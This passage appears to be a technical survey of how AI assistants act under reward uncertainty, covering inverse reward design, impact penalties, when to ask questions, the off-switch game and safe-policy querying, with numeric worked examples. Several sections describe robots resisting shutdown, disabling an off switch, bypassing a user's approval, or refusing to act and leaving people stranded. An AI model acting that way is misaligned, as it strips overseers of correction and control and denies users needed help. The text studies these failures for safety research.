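P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the behavior produced by the written reward scores under the intended reward in the test settings, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a belief about the intended reward. The test maps contained no lava, so a reward that punishes lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, though it learns a good deal about dirt and grass.

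Averaging over this belief would ignore how much the candidates disagree, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of candidate rewards and use maximin, which chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward. Suppose a shortcut over lava is worth between −5 and 15, with an average of 5, and the long way around is worth 3. The shortcut has the higher average, but the robot goes around because the shortcut could be worth as little as −5.

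Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps that were 5 percent lava and counted how often the robot entered it. Their method largely kept the robot out of lava, both when it had a sensor reading for each terrain and when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no lava indicator. It did much worse when the robot saw only the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, which sometimes labeled lava as a target. Planning against the worst candidate reward at each step was more robust than using one worst candidate for the whole path, probably because a single sampled reward that penalizes a dangerous terrain is then enough to make the robot avoid it.

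Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution has a drawback. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids anything unfamiliar, even something as valuable as a giant pot of gold.

### Choosing a zero point

Adding 20 to every value under reward 1 showed that worst-case planning depends on where each reward has its zero. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why inverse reward design has this problem. The robot can infer from the evidence how options compare under each candidate, but not the absolute level of their values, so each sampled reward represents a family of rewards that differ by a constant.

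The remedy is to pick a reference behavior and measure every candidate from there. The assistant then chooses the action a that maximizes

min over R of [Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,reference)]

If the reference is doing nothing, doing nothing always scores 0. Another action scores above 0 only if it is better than doing nothing under every candidate reward. This is Bewley's inertia rule with an added way to choose among the acceptable departures. The assistant takes the one with the largest guaranteed gain. If the reference is instead the best available value under each reward, the score is the negative of the action's largest regret, and the rule becomes minimax regret.

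The next table gives each action's lowest score in the original hall, where doing nothing is worth 2.

| Action | Measured from doing nothing | Measured from throwing away | Measured from the best value under each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the boxes away | −2 | 0 | −10 |
| Unpack them | −2 | −10 | −10 |
| Move them to the garage | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −8 | −8 |

An assistant that has always thrown boxes away, and compares its options with doing that, will throw them away again. If the garage is locked, it will still throw the boxes away, while an assistant that compares its options with doing nothing will leave them in the hall, even though the boxes and the user's possible wishes are the same in both cases.

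Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references. The first was the robot's initial state, which tends to keep the robot in place when its reward estimates vary a lot. The second was the average behavior that the written reward produced on the test maps, which makes the robot fall back on what worked there. The third adjusted each candidate reward for the total reward available on the map, which is roughly like measuring regret. The average behavior from the test maps worked best. The researchers think this is because the new maps usually had a path similar to those on the test maps, and they expect the right reference to depend on the situation.

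Measuring rewards from doing nothing can also hide how bad inaction is, because one candidate reward can rule out every other action even if it assigns them only a small loss. Suppose the ambulance crew is waiting, and the assistant adds a third candidate reward, under which the boxes are evidence that nobody should touch and every other action is worth 1 less than doing nothing. The garage gains 26 under each of the first two rewards, but its lowest score is −1, which is below the 0 for doing nothing, so the assistant leaves the crew stuck.

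Some formal models make inaction safe by assumption. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the reward for abstaining is always 0, while the reward for acting is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The paper proves that an algorithm that always acts on the first round can have infinite expected regret, but this supports abstaining only where abstaining is harmless. Hadfield-Menell also gives being off a value of 0 in the off-switch game, where a robot can let a person switch it off, but there the 0 is only a reference point for measuring the value of the robot's action. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives doing nothing its own estimated value. When deferring to the person isn't the best choice, the assistant either acts or does nothing, depending on which has the higher estimate.

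### When the assistant will learn the reward later

The strongest argument for waiting is that the user may soon make the reward clear. Turner and colleagues model this situation as a "delayed specification assistance game," in which the user reveals the entire reward function at a random time. Until then, the assistant can't learn anything about the reward or make the user reveal it sooner. Once it knows the reward, it follows an optimal policy.

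If the answer arrives with the same probability p at every step, the assistant can plan for the waiting period as though it had a single known reward at each state s:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × E[R(s)] + p × E[V*_R(s)]

V*_R(s) is the best value the assistant could get from s if R were the true reward, and both averages are over its belief about R. The assistant also replaces its discount factor γ with (1 − p)γ. The formula weights reward in the meantime and the ability to do well later, the two parts from the restaurant example. Turner and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary planning problem that can be solved efficiently, while planning with hidden information is generally intractable.

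The value of waiting depends heavily on how long the user takes to answer. Suppose the blocked hall reduces the reward by 1 an hour, the boxes are safe there, and the assistant can still earn 10 by doing the right thing once the user answers. If the user answers with probability p each hour, the expected wait is 1/p hours, so waiting is worth 10 − 1/p under either reward. When p is 1/2, waiting is worth 8, more than the garage's 6. When p is 1/5, waiting is worth 5 and the garage is better.

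Turner and colleagues also rewrite the objective to compare the assistant's position with where it would have been after doing nothing. This doesn't change what the assistant should do, because it subtracts the same amount from every plan's score. An assistant that averages over its candidate rewards can therefore use inaction as a zero point without favoring it, but one that plans for the worst case cannot.

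Turner and colleagues tested an older method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The assistant receives its stated reward minus a penalty for any change in how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen rewards, compared with the no-op. They let this assistant and one without the penalty act for ten steps in two small grid worlds, then scored how well each could do under a true reward that neither had seen. The side effect to avoid is shoving a crate into a corner in the Options world and bumping into a person in the Damage world.

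| AUP's advantage over the assistant without a penalty | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random rewards with a higher score | 78% | 49% |
| Average advantage on those rewards | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median advantage on those rewards | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Advantage when the true reward penalizes the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| Advantage under the opposite of that reward | −2 | −20 |

The large advantages are weak evidence, because earlier researchers designed AUP to pass these tests. The small losses under the opposite reward are more informative, since they show that the assistant gave up little by being careful. On random rewards in Damage, AUP won no more often than chance would predict, and Turner and colleagues don't know why. Random rewards are also a poor model of what people ask for.

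An assistant's ability to serve many rewards isn't always good for its user. The assistant might preserve that ability by preventing people from correcting it, or wander so far that they can no longer reach it.

### Options that lapse

Doing nothing preserves options only while nothing else changes the situation. If nobody disturbs the boxes in the hall for a week, the assistant will still be able to throw them away or unpack them. If the cleaner is coming to remove them at noon, inaction preserves both options only until then. After that, the highest possible reward is 10 if the user wanted the boxes gone and 0 if the user wanted the contents, less the fee. Moving the boxes to the garage before noon keeps both options available.

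Krakovna and colleagues built two toy environments that show why no simple rule about preserving options works in every case. In one, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end unless an assistant acts. In the other, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. An assistant that tries to keep its starting state reachable takes the sushi off the belt, since nobody can bring the dish back after the diner eats it. The assistant should leave the sushi alone, because whether to eat it is the diner's choice.

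The vase also shows how using inaction as the baseline can reward sabotage. Suppose a penalty compares the world with how it would look had the assistant never acted. The vase would have broken, so an intact vase adds to the penalty. The assistant lifts the vase off the belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back to reduce the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removes this incentive.

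But undoing an earlier action is sometimes right. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an assistant that opens the front door to go shopping. It should close the door behind it, because the wind could otherwise knock over a vase. With the step-by-step comparison, the assistant receives the penalty for the future broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

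Lindner and colleagues also describe environments in which small actions have large and unpredictable effects. Almost anything the assistant does there makes the world very different from how it would be if the assistant did nothing, so a penalty on change either stops it from acting or is too weak to prevent real harm.

### Defaults other than standing still

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction is the wrong default for tasks that need continuous control. A car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash, and an assistant that takes over from a human driver starts with the car already moving. They suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe, but note that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, which leaves the road clear, unlike stopping at an intersection.

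A person can also provide the default. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that assigns negative value to unfamiliar situations and can hand control to a mentor. The mentor has to know one safe action, which is easier than recognizing every catastrophic one. In the ambulance case, the mentor could be a neighbor who knows to push the boxes against the wall. This works only if someone is available in time.

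*AgentAbstain* (2026) counts both abstaining too little and abstaining too much as calibration failures. One reason it gives for abstaining is that an instruction has several readings that call for different actions, as "deal with the boxes in the hall" does. But an agent abstains too much if it refuses whenever a user clearly asks for something that departs from the usual policy.

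## Calculations of when a question is worth asking first

An assistant that leaves the boxes in the hall learns nothing about what the user wants. Asking would settle the matter, but it takes up the user's time and may hold up the work until the reply comes. To decide whether to ask first, the assistant can work out what an answer is worth and weigh that against the user's time and the delay.

### The ask-or-act threshold

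The assistant should ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues) turned this rule into a procedure for a robot whose operator can't watch it all the time. For each question it could ask, the robot works out the best plan after each possible answer and averages the improvements, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the best question has a positive value, the robot asks it, and otherwise it acts on what it knows. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same rule at every turn of a conversation.

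An answer can lower the value the robot expects, for example by showing that the job is worth less to the user than the robot thought. Cohn and colleagues therefore evaluate both the old plan and the new one under the belief the robot holds after the answer. The new plan is the best one under that belief, so the improvement is never negative.

In the hall, let p be the probability of reward 1 and m the value of the garage. A full and truthful answer is then worth

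10 − max(10p, 10(1 − p), m)

If the assistant considers the candidate rewards equally likely, the value of asking is 4 when the garage is worth 6 and 5 when it is worth 4. A good compromise lowers the value of asking because the assistant loses less by acting without asking. The table starts with equally likely rewards, a garage worth 6, a truthful answer and a penalty of 2 for asking, then changes one assumption at a time.

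| Change | Best expected value without asking | Value of the answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | Ask |
| Garage worth 4 | 5 | 5 | Ask |
| Garage worth 9 | 9 | 1 | Garage |
| 90 percent sure of reward 1 | 9 | 1 | Throw away |
| Every value divided by 10 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Garage |
| Answer right 70 percent of the time | 6 | 1 | Garage |
| Question costs 5 | 6 | 4 | Garage |

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how unsure the assistant is. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) argues that uncertainty should matter most when mistakes are serious. If every value were a tenth as large, the assistant would be just as unsure, but a mistake would lose too little to be worth preventing with a question.

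An unreliable answer is worth even less to an assistant with a strong belief. Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure that the user wants the boxes gone, and the answer is right 80 percent of the time. Even if the answer indicates that the user wants the contents, there is still a 69 percent chance that the user wants the boxes gone, so the assistant throws them away. The question is worthless because either answer leads to the same action.

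*SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a similar instruction from OpenAI, which tells its assistants to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against the downsides of asking. The assistant should typically attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious, the request is completely unclear, or the task is too hard with the information available. One of OpenAI's examples of a serious mistake is sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse.

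The choice of question matters too. In a small grid world with unknown rewards, Cohn and colleagues' procedure picked questions that raised the robot's average reward by 1.23, compared with 0.85 for random questions. Neither kind of question is worth asking if the act of asking lowers the reward by more than that kind's figure. *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) shows that when a robot asks its operator to pick the best of k options, it can offer only policies without making the question less valuable. In the hall, "Shall I throw them away or unpack them?" has the full value of 4. For the pie, offering two of the three fillings is worth 3.3 and offering all three is worth 6.7.

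Cohn and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal if the robot can ask only one question and never changes its plan after the answer. If it can ask more than one, the rule may stop too early. Suppose each answer in the hall is right 60 percent of the time, and errors are independent. One answer is worth nothing, because following it has an expected value of 6, the same as the garage, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask. But two answers are worth 0.48, because when they agree the assistant is 69 percent sure and can do better than the garage.

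### Asking now or asking later

An assistant that plans to ask a question can still choose when to ask it. Suppose asking lowers the reward by c no matter when the assistant asks, and waiting for the reply before doing anything else lowers it by a further d.

| Plan | Expected loss compared with knowing the reward from the start |
|---|---|
| Ask, wait for the reply, then act | c + d |
| Act now and get the answer after one step | c + the cost of acting before the answer |
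| Never ask | The value of a full answer |

Asking first is the only best choice when its loss, c + d, is smaller than the loss from never asking and the loss from acting before asking. In the hall example, suppose the question adds a loss of 2 and leaving the hall blocked until the user replies adds a loss of 1. Asking first then loses 3, never asking loses 4, and acting before asking loses 6.

If some first action is good under every candidate reward, such as making the pie crust, the robot can ask later without losing anything. But even when no such action exists, asking first isn't always worth it. In the version where Alice might want ice cream, starting the crust before asking lowers the reward by only 0.1 on average. If calling her at work lowers the reward by 0.5 more than asking her at home, the robot should start the crust and ask later.

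This reasoning assumes that the reply arrives as soon as the robot asks. If Alice takes an hour to answer messages, the robot should send the question before it starts the crust, so that it has the reply when it needs it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyze this kind of delay. Their agent lacks one piece of information. It can search old records, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer.

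In their numerical example, each period of delay costs 1, a search costs 0.1, and sending a question and getting an answer cost 1 each. The person is available half the time, and a single search finds the information half the time. An agent with no other work should search first, for an expected total cost of 3.1, compared with 3.3 if it asks at once. With one period of other work left, asking at once costs 3.55 and searching first costs 3.6. The order reverses because the agent can work while it waits for a reply, whereas a search delays the work. Asking at once also means the person answers more often, 75 percent of the time instead of 50.

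When several agents share one person, one agent's question also delays the others. Suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers them, and each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one and 1 for the other. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total penalty.

### Guessing and being corrected

An agent can guess instead of asking if the user will notice a mistake and can easily fix it. If the guess is right with probability p and fixing a wrong one reduces reward by k, guessing loses (1 − p)k on average. While the boxes are still in the bin outside, k might be 3, so a guess with a 50% chance of being right loses 1.5 on average, less than the 2 lost by asking. Once the truck has taken the boxes, k is 10 and the same guess loses 5 on average.

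*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method built on this comparison. A language model lists several things the user might want and simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action. The agent asks only if the net value of asking is higher than the value of acting now.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated users. When users could correct answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR running on a small model needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. On household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained for the task satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and in the cooking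 test it had to finish asking before it started work, so the test did not cover starting with the crust.

### The off-switch game

An assistant can also announce what it plans to do and let the user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth u to the person. The person knows u, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then allows the action or switches the robot off.

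Acting is worth E[u] and switching off is worth 0. A rational person allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is never less than either alternative, and it is more than both if the robot thinks u could be either positive or negative. Deferring helps for the same reason as asking a question, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good.

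Suppose the assistant can only throw away the boxes in the hall or leave them there. Compared with leaving them, throwing them away is worth 8 under reward 1 and −2 under reward 2. If the assistant thinks the two rewards are equally likely, throwing the boxes away has an expected value of 3, and deferring to the user has an expected value of 4. The difference of 1 is again the value of information, so if consulting the user reduces the reward by 2, the assistant should throw the boxes away without asking.

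The advantage also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. The table shows the values under the robot's own belief when the person makes the wrong decision with a fixed probability.

| Robot's probability for reward 1 | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Deferring, 5 percent errors | Deferring, 30 percent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 95 percent | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

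At even odds that its action is good, the robot should defer if the person errs less than 20 percent of the time. If the robot is 95 percent sure, the limit falls to 1.3 percent. If it is 95 percent sure but the true probability is 50 percent, and the person errs 5 percent of the time, the robot acts alone and gets 3 on average, when deferring would have given it 3.75.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief and to people who err at different rates on good and bad actions. If the robot would otherwise act, it should defer when the expected losses the person prevents exceed the expected gains the person blocks.

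Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how steeply the probability of approval rises with u, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. When the robot is nearly certain, the first term is close to zero, and any chance of a mistaken correction counts against deferring. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what to do, and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

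Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached a similar conclusion for a robot that learns from a person's choices, such as which of two risotto recipes they prefer. When the person sometimes chooses wrongly, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

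### How fragile is the incentive to defer?

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how a programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the person knows which. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at 54. It then expects the risky action to be better than the safe one whatever the person wants, and ignores an order to shut down. The person loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Gains in the other cases can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

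Defenders of the approach can reply that the robot's list of candidate rewards was too short. Suppose the faulty robot had given the correct reward a probability of 10 percent, and people order a shutdown by mistake at most 1 percent of the time. After a shutdown order, the robot would be at least 84 percent sure that the action was worth −50, so it would stop.

Carey doubts that designers can anticipate every error, because reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. He prefers a small, verified component that always obeys a shutdown order, which raises the expected value of his game to 0.9. This safeguard still fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown button works.

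The original game also has only one round, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide. With more rounds, a shutdown order may show only that the first proposal was bad, so the robot has a reason to stay on and propose something else. One remedy is to let the person say "wait" as well as "off", so that "off" means no other proposal is worth hearing.

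*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an assistant that learns a person's preferences will obey. The assistant must know the person's values, control whether it shuts down, and know what the person has observed. The person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. Many realistic cases do not meet these conditions.

People often can't see everything that an assistant sees. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant may then do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. In one example, an assistant writes code to delete files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has written. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

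| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and defer only on modern code, for an average of 1.75. The user then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks for approval.

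Deferring becomes worthwhile again if the assistant can tell the user which kind of code it has written. The user then approves only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can report everything it observes can always defer without loss. Giving the user only part of that information does not always make the assistant defer more. In another version of the example, giving the user more information raised the average from 1 to 1.33 but led the assistant to defer less.

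Garber and colleagues worry even about an assistant that bypasses the user only when this serves the user better, because the reward in the model may not capture everything the user cares about. They leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

### When the user's actions answer the question

The user may reveal the reward by starting on the task, without being asked. How much the assistant learns depends on whether users with different goals would act differently. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person and the robot will each add one. Shape 1 needs both new blocks at the side, and shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top.

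The person puts a block at the side. This suits both shapes, but it is the only good move for shape 1, while someone building shape 2 could equally well have started on top. Suppose the robot expects people to choose at random between equally good moves. If b was its probability for shape 1, its new probability is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper bound, because the formula assumes the person never makes a bad move. With b = 0.2, the robot's belief in shape 1 rises only to one third, so it puts its block on top and completes shape 2. If the person had started on top, the robot would have ruled out shape 1 and put its block at the side, which also completes shape 2. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants shape 1 can't get it.

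The ceiling disappears if the robot reads the move as a deliberate signal. To do this, it imagines a person who is dealing with the simpler robot just described and knows that it sometimes picks the worse move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give each correct block a value of 1 and each wrong block −1. With b = 0.2 and a moderate amount of randomness in the simpler robot's choices, the person's moves have these expected values:

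| Person's move | If the person wants shape 1 | If the person wants shape 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants shape 2 should now start on top, because that makes the simpler robot less uncertain about where to put its own block. Since only a person who wants shape 1 should start at the side, the robot can treat a block there as proof of shape 1 and add its own block at the side. The person loses nothing by signaling this way, because starting on top was already one of the two good moves for shape 2.

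Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result whenever each goal has its own signal and signaling doesn't reduce the reward. They don't cover games in which one move is the best signal for several goals. The proof also assumes that the person is nearly rational. At b = 0.2, the robot should complete shape 1 only if people who want shape 2 start at the side less than a quarter of the time.

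Hadfield-Menell found, in a different assistance problem, that communication of this kind can work extremely well but can also fail badly if the person's code doesn't match the robot's reading of it. This happens in the block game if the person isn't signaling at all and chooses at random between equally good moves. The simpler robot, which always completes shape 2, is then wrong 20 percent of the time. The robot that treats every move as a signal is wrong 40 percent of the time, because half of the people who want shape 2 start at the side.

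## Algorithms that must ask when the candidates disagree

An assistant that weighs the value of an answer against the user's time may guess. Some designers don't allow guessing because they want to guarantee that the assistant never does something the user might forbid. If no useful plan is safe under every candidate reward, the assistant has to ask, and the designer tries to keep the number of questions small.

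### A robot with no safe route

*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. It could cross a carpet and dirty it, or move one of two boxes and then open a door. The user mentioned only the switch, so the robot doesn't know whether she would mind any of these side effects.

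The robot describes the building with a list of features, such as whether the carpet is clean and where each box is. A feature is free if the robot may change it and locked if it may not. At the start, the robot doesn't know whether many of the features are free or locked. Each way of sorting these unknown features into free and locked is a candidate reward, so 14 unknown features give 16,384 candidates.

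A safe policy has to reach the goal and change only features that the robot knows are free. Standing still, the default action, changes nothing but never reaches the switch, so it isn't a safe policy. Choosing at random between the carpet and the boxes isn't safe either, because both routes might change something locked. The robot therefore asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it can't reach the goal safely.

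A dominating policy is the best safe policy for some way of sorting the unknown features into free ones, which the robot may change, and locked ones, which it may not. The robot needs to ask only about features that at least one dominating policy changes, so it can ignore a box in a far corner that no good route disturbs. To find the dominating policies, the robot first plans as though every unknown feature were free. It then locks different combinations of the features this plan changes, plans again for each combination, and continues until no new features appear. In the worst case, each additional relevant feature doubles the number of plans.

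### Two conditions for stopping

In a smaller example, the robot has two possible routes. One changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. The robot can prove that no safe policy exists by finding that feature 1 is locked or that features 2 and 3 both are, because either result means every route changes a locked feature.

To prove that a safe policy exists, the robot can look for free features in the sets of unknown features that could rule one out, called irreducible infeasible sets. When every unknown feature outside such a set is free, no safe policy exists if all the features in the set are locked, but one does exist if any of them is free. The example has two such sets, {1} and {2,3}.

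| Conclusion | What the robot has to find | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A safe policy exists | A free feature in every irreducible infeasible set | 1 is free, and so is 2 or 3 |
| No safe policy exists | A locked feature in every dominating policy | 1 is locked, or both 2 and 3 are |

Both conditions are versions of the set cover problem, where the aim is to cover every set on a list with as few choices as possible. The robot's version is harder because the robot chooses the questions but not the answers, and it doesn't know in advance which condition it will be able to meet.

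Zhang and colleagues also give a shortcut for listing the infeasible sets. It keeps only sets that share exactly one feature with each dominating policy, so it can miss some. If three routes need features {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, locking any two features blocks all three. But each pair shares two features with one of the routes, so the shortcut finds no sets. A program should therefore use the definition instead.

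### Which feature to ask about first

Suppose that feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6. A robot that asks about feature 1 first can stop after one question half the time, because both routes need that feature. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked. The average number of questions is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

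A simpler rule is to pursue the route most likely to be safe and ask first about its most promising feature, which here is feature 2 or 3. If the robot starts with feature 2, it always needs at least two questions. It needs a third if feature 2 is locked and feature 3 is free, which has probability 0.24, so it asks 2.24 questions on average. This rule leaves for last the question that could settle everything.

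Zhang and colleagues propose a heuristic that scores each feature by adding two parts. The first is the share of the remaining infeasible sets that the robot can expect to cover by asking about the feature. The second is the share of the remaining routes that it can expect to rule out. Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and the others score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about feature 1 first.

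This score can lead to extra questions when one conclusion is much more likely than the other. If feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the heuristic still starts with feature 1 and needs 2.71 questions on average. But a safe route exists only 17 percent of the time, so the robot should try to prove that there is none by asking about features 2 and 3 first, which takes 2.09 questions on average. A second heuristic finds this order by also calculating how likely each conclusion is.

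*Evaluation of DNF Formulas* (Allen, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2013) proved, for an equivalent problem, that no efficient method can find the best order of questions in every case unless P = NP. The result holds even if all questions are equally burdensome and each route needs only two features. If every feature is almost certainly locked, the best plan is to ask about the smallest group of features that includes at least one from each route. Finding that group is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

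A rule similar to the first heuristic has a guarantee. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik, 2013) studies how to find out whether a logical formula is true with as little testing of its variables as possible. In the robot's case, the method asks the question with the largest expected reduction in the number of routes still open times the number of infeasible sets still uncovered. With d routes and k infeasible sets, the average number of questions is at most ln(kd) + 1 times the minimum.

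For the two-route example, this limit is about 2.4 times the minimum. When safe routes are unlikely, the product rule makes the same mistake as the first heuristic, but its 2.71 questions are only 1.3 times the minimum. The rule needs complete lists of routes and infeasible sets, which can be very long. Zhang and colleagues leave a guarantee for their own heuristics to future work.

### Tests with carpets

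Zhang and colleagues tested the heuristics in a simulated six-by-six grid, where a robot had to reach a switch in the opposite corner. They placed five walls and 10, 12 or 14 carpets at random, and ran 200 trials for each number of carpets. The robot didn't know which carpets it was allowed to dirty, and the probability that it was allowed to dirty each one was also random.

Both heuristics needed fewer questions than the simpler rules, and close to the minimum number. With 14 carpets, calculating the best question took about 41 seconds, while the heuristics were much faster. The second heuristic came slightly closer to the minimum than the first but took slightly longer to compute. The simpler rules did well when nearly all the carpets were free or nearly all were locked, because the robot could then concentrate on one conclusion.

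They also tried a ten-by-ten grid with 40 carpets, where listing every route would have taken too long. The robot spent five seconds building partial lists, chose a question from those, and used ordinary planning to check whether it could stop. The second heuristic again did best. The simulated user always answered correctly, so these tests measure only how well the robot chooses its questions.

### Improving on a safe policy

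The problem is easier when the robot already has a safe policy. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) lets the robot ask the user one question about at most k features. The robot picks the question with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the value lost by not asking a better question of the same size.

Suppose the robot knows a slow safe route worth 2. Crossing a carpet would be worth 10 and crossing a rug 6, but the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that only the rug is free, for a regret of 4. If it asks about the rug, the worst case is that only the carpet is free, for a regret of 8. So it asks about the carpet, even if the carpet is almost certainly locked.

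This method depends on the slow route, because without it a robot that gets an unfavorable answer has no safe policy and the regret calculation has no starting value. A robot can combine the two methods by asking until it finds a safe policy, then using any remaining questions to look for a better one.

### Asking with the leftover probability

An assistant can also avoid listing features by copying a person. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe an imitator that can hand any choice to a human demonstrator. It has a list of models of how the demonstrator chooses, instead of candidate rewards. It updates each model's probability whenever the demonstrator makes a choice.

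At each step, the imitator ranks the models from most to least probable. It keeps a model if that model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of the model and all those ranked above it. If α is 0.05 and three models have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent, the imitator keeps the first two. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest that any of the kept models assigns to that action. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator.

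Suppose the imitator takes two models seriously in the hall.

| Action | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 | Probability that the imitator does it unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the boxes away | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Unpack them | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Move them to the garage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to 0.4, so the imitator asks with probability 0.6. It uses the garage without asking only as often as both models predict the demonstrator would, rather than looking for a compromise.

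If model 1 always throws the boxes away and model 2 always unpacks them, the lowest probability for every action is zero, so the imitator always asks. This can happen even when no two models disagree completely. In the lunch example, suppose each of three models chooses at random between the two best lunches under one of the rewards. Each lunch has probability zero under one of the three models, so the imitator always asks.

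More generally, suppose each model chooses at random among the actions that are best under one candidate reward. The imitator is then certain to ask exactly when no action is best under all the rewards behind the models it considers plausible. Every possible answer then rules out at least one of these models, because each action has probability zero under at least one of them. If the true model is on a list of N models, the imitator therefore asks at most N − 1 such questions.

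### What the imitator guarantees

Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as it would for a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that if the true model is on the list, the probability of asking shrinks toward zero. More precisely, the sum of the cubes of this probability over all steps has a finite expected value. This implies that the expected number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), though the imitator may never stop asking altogether.

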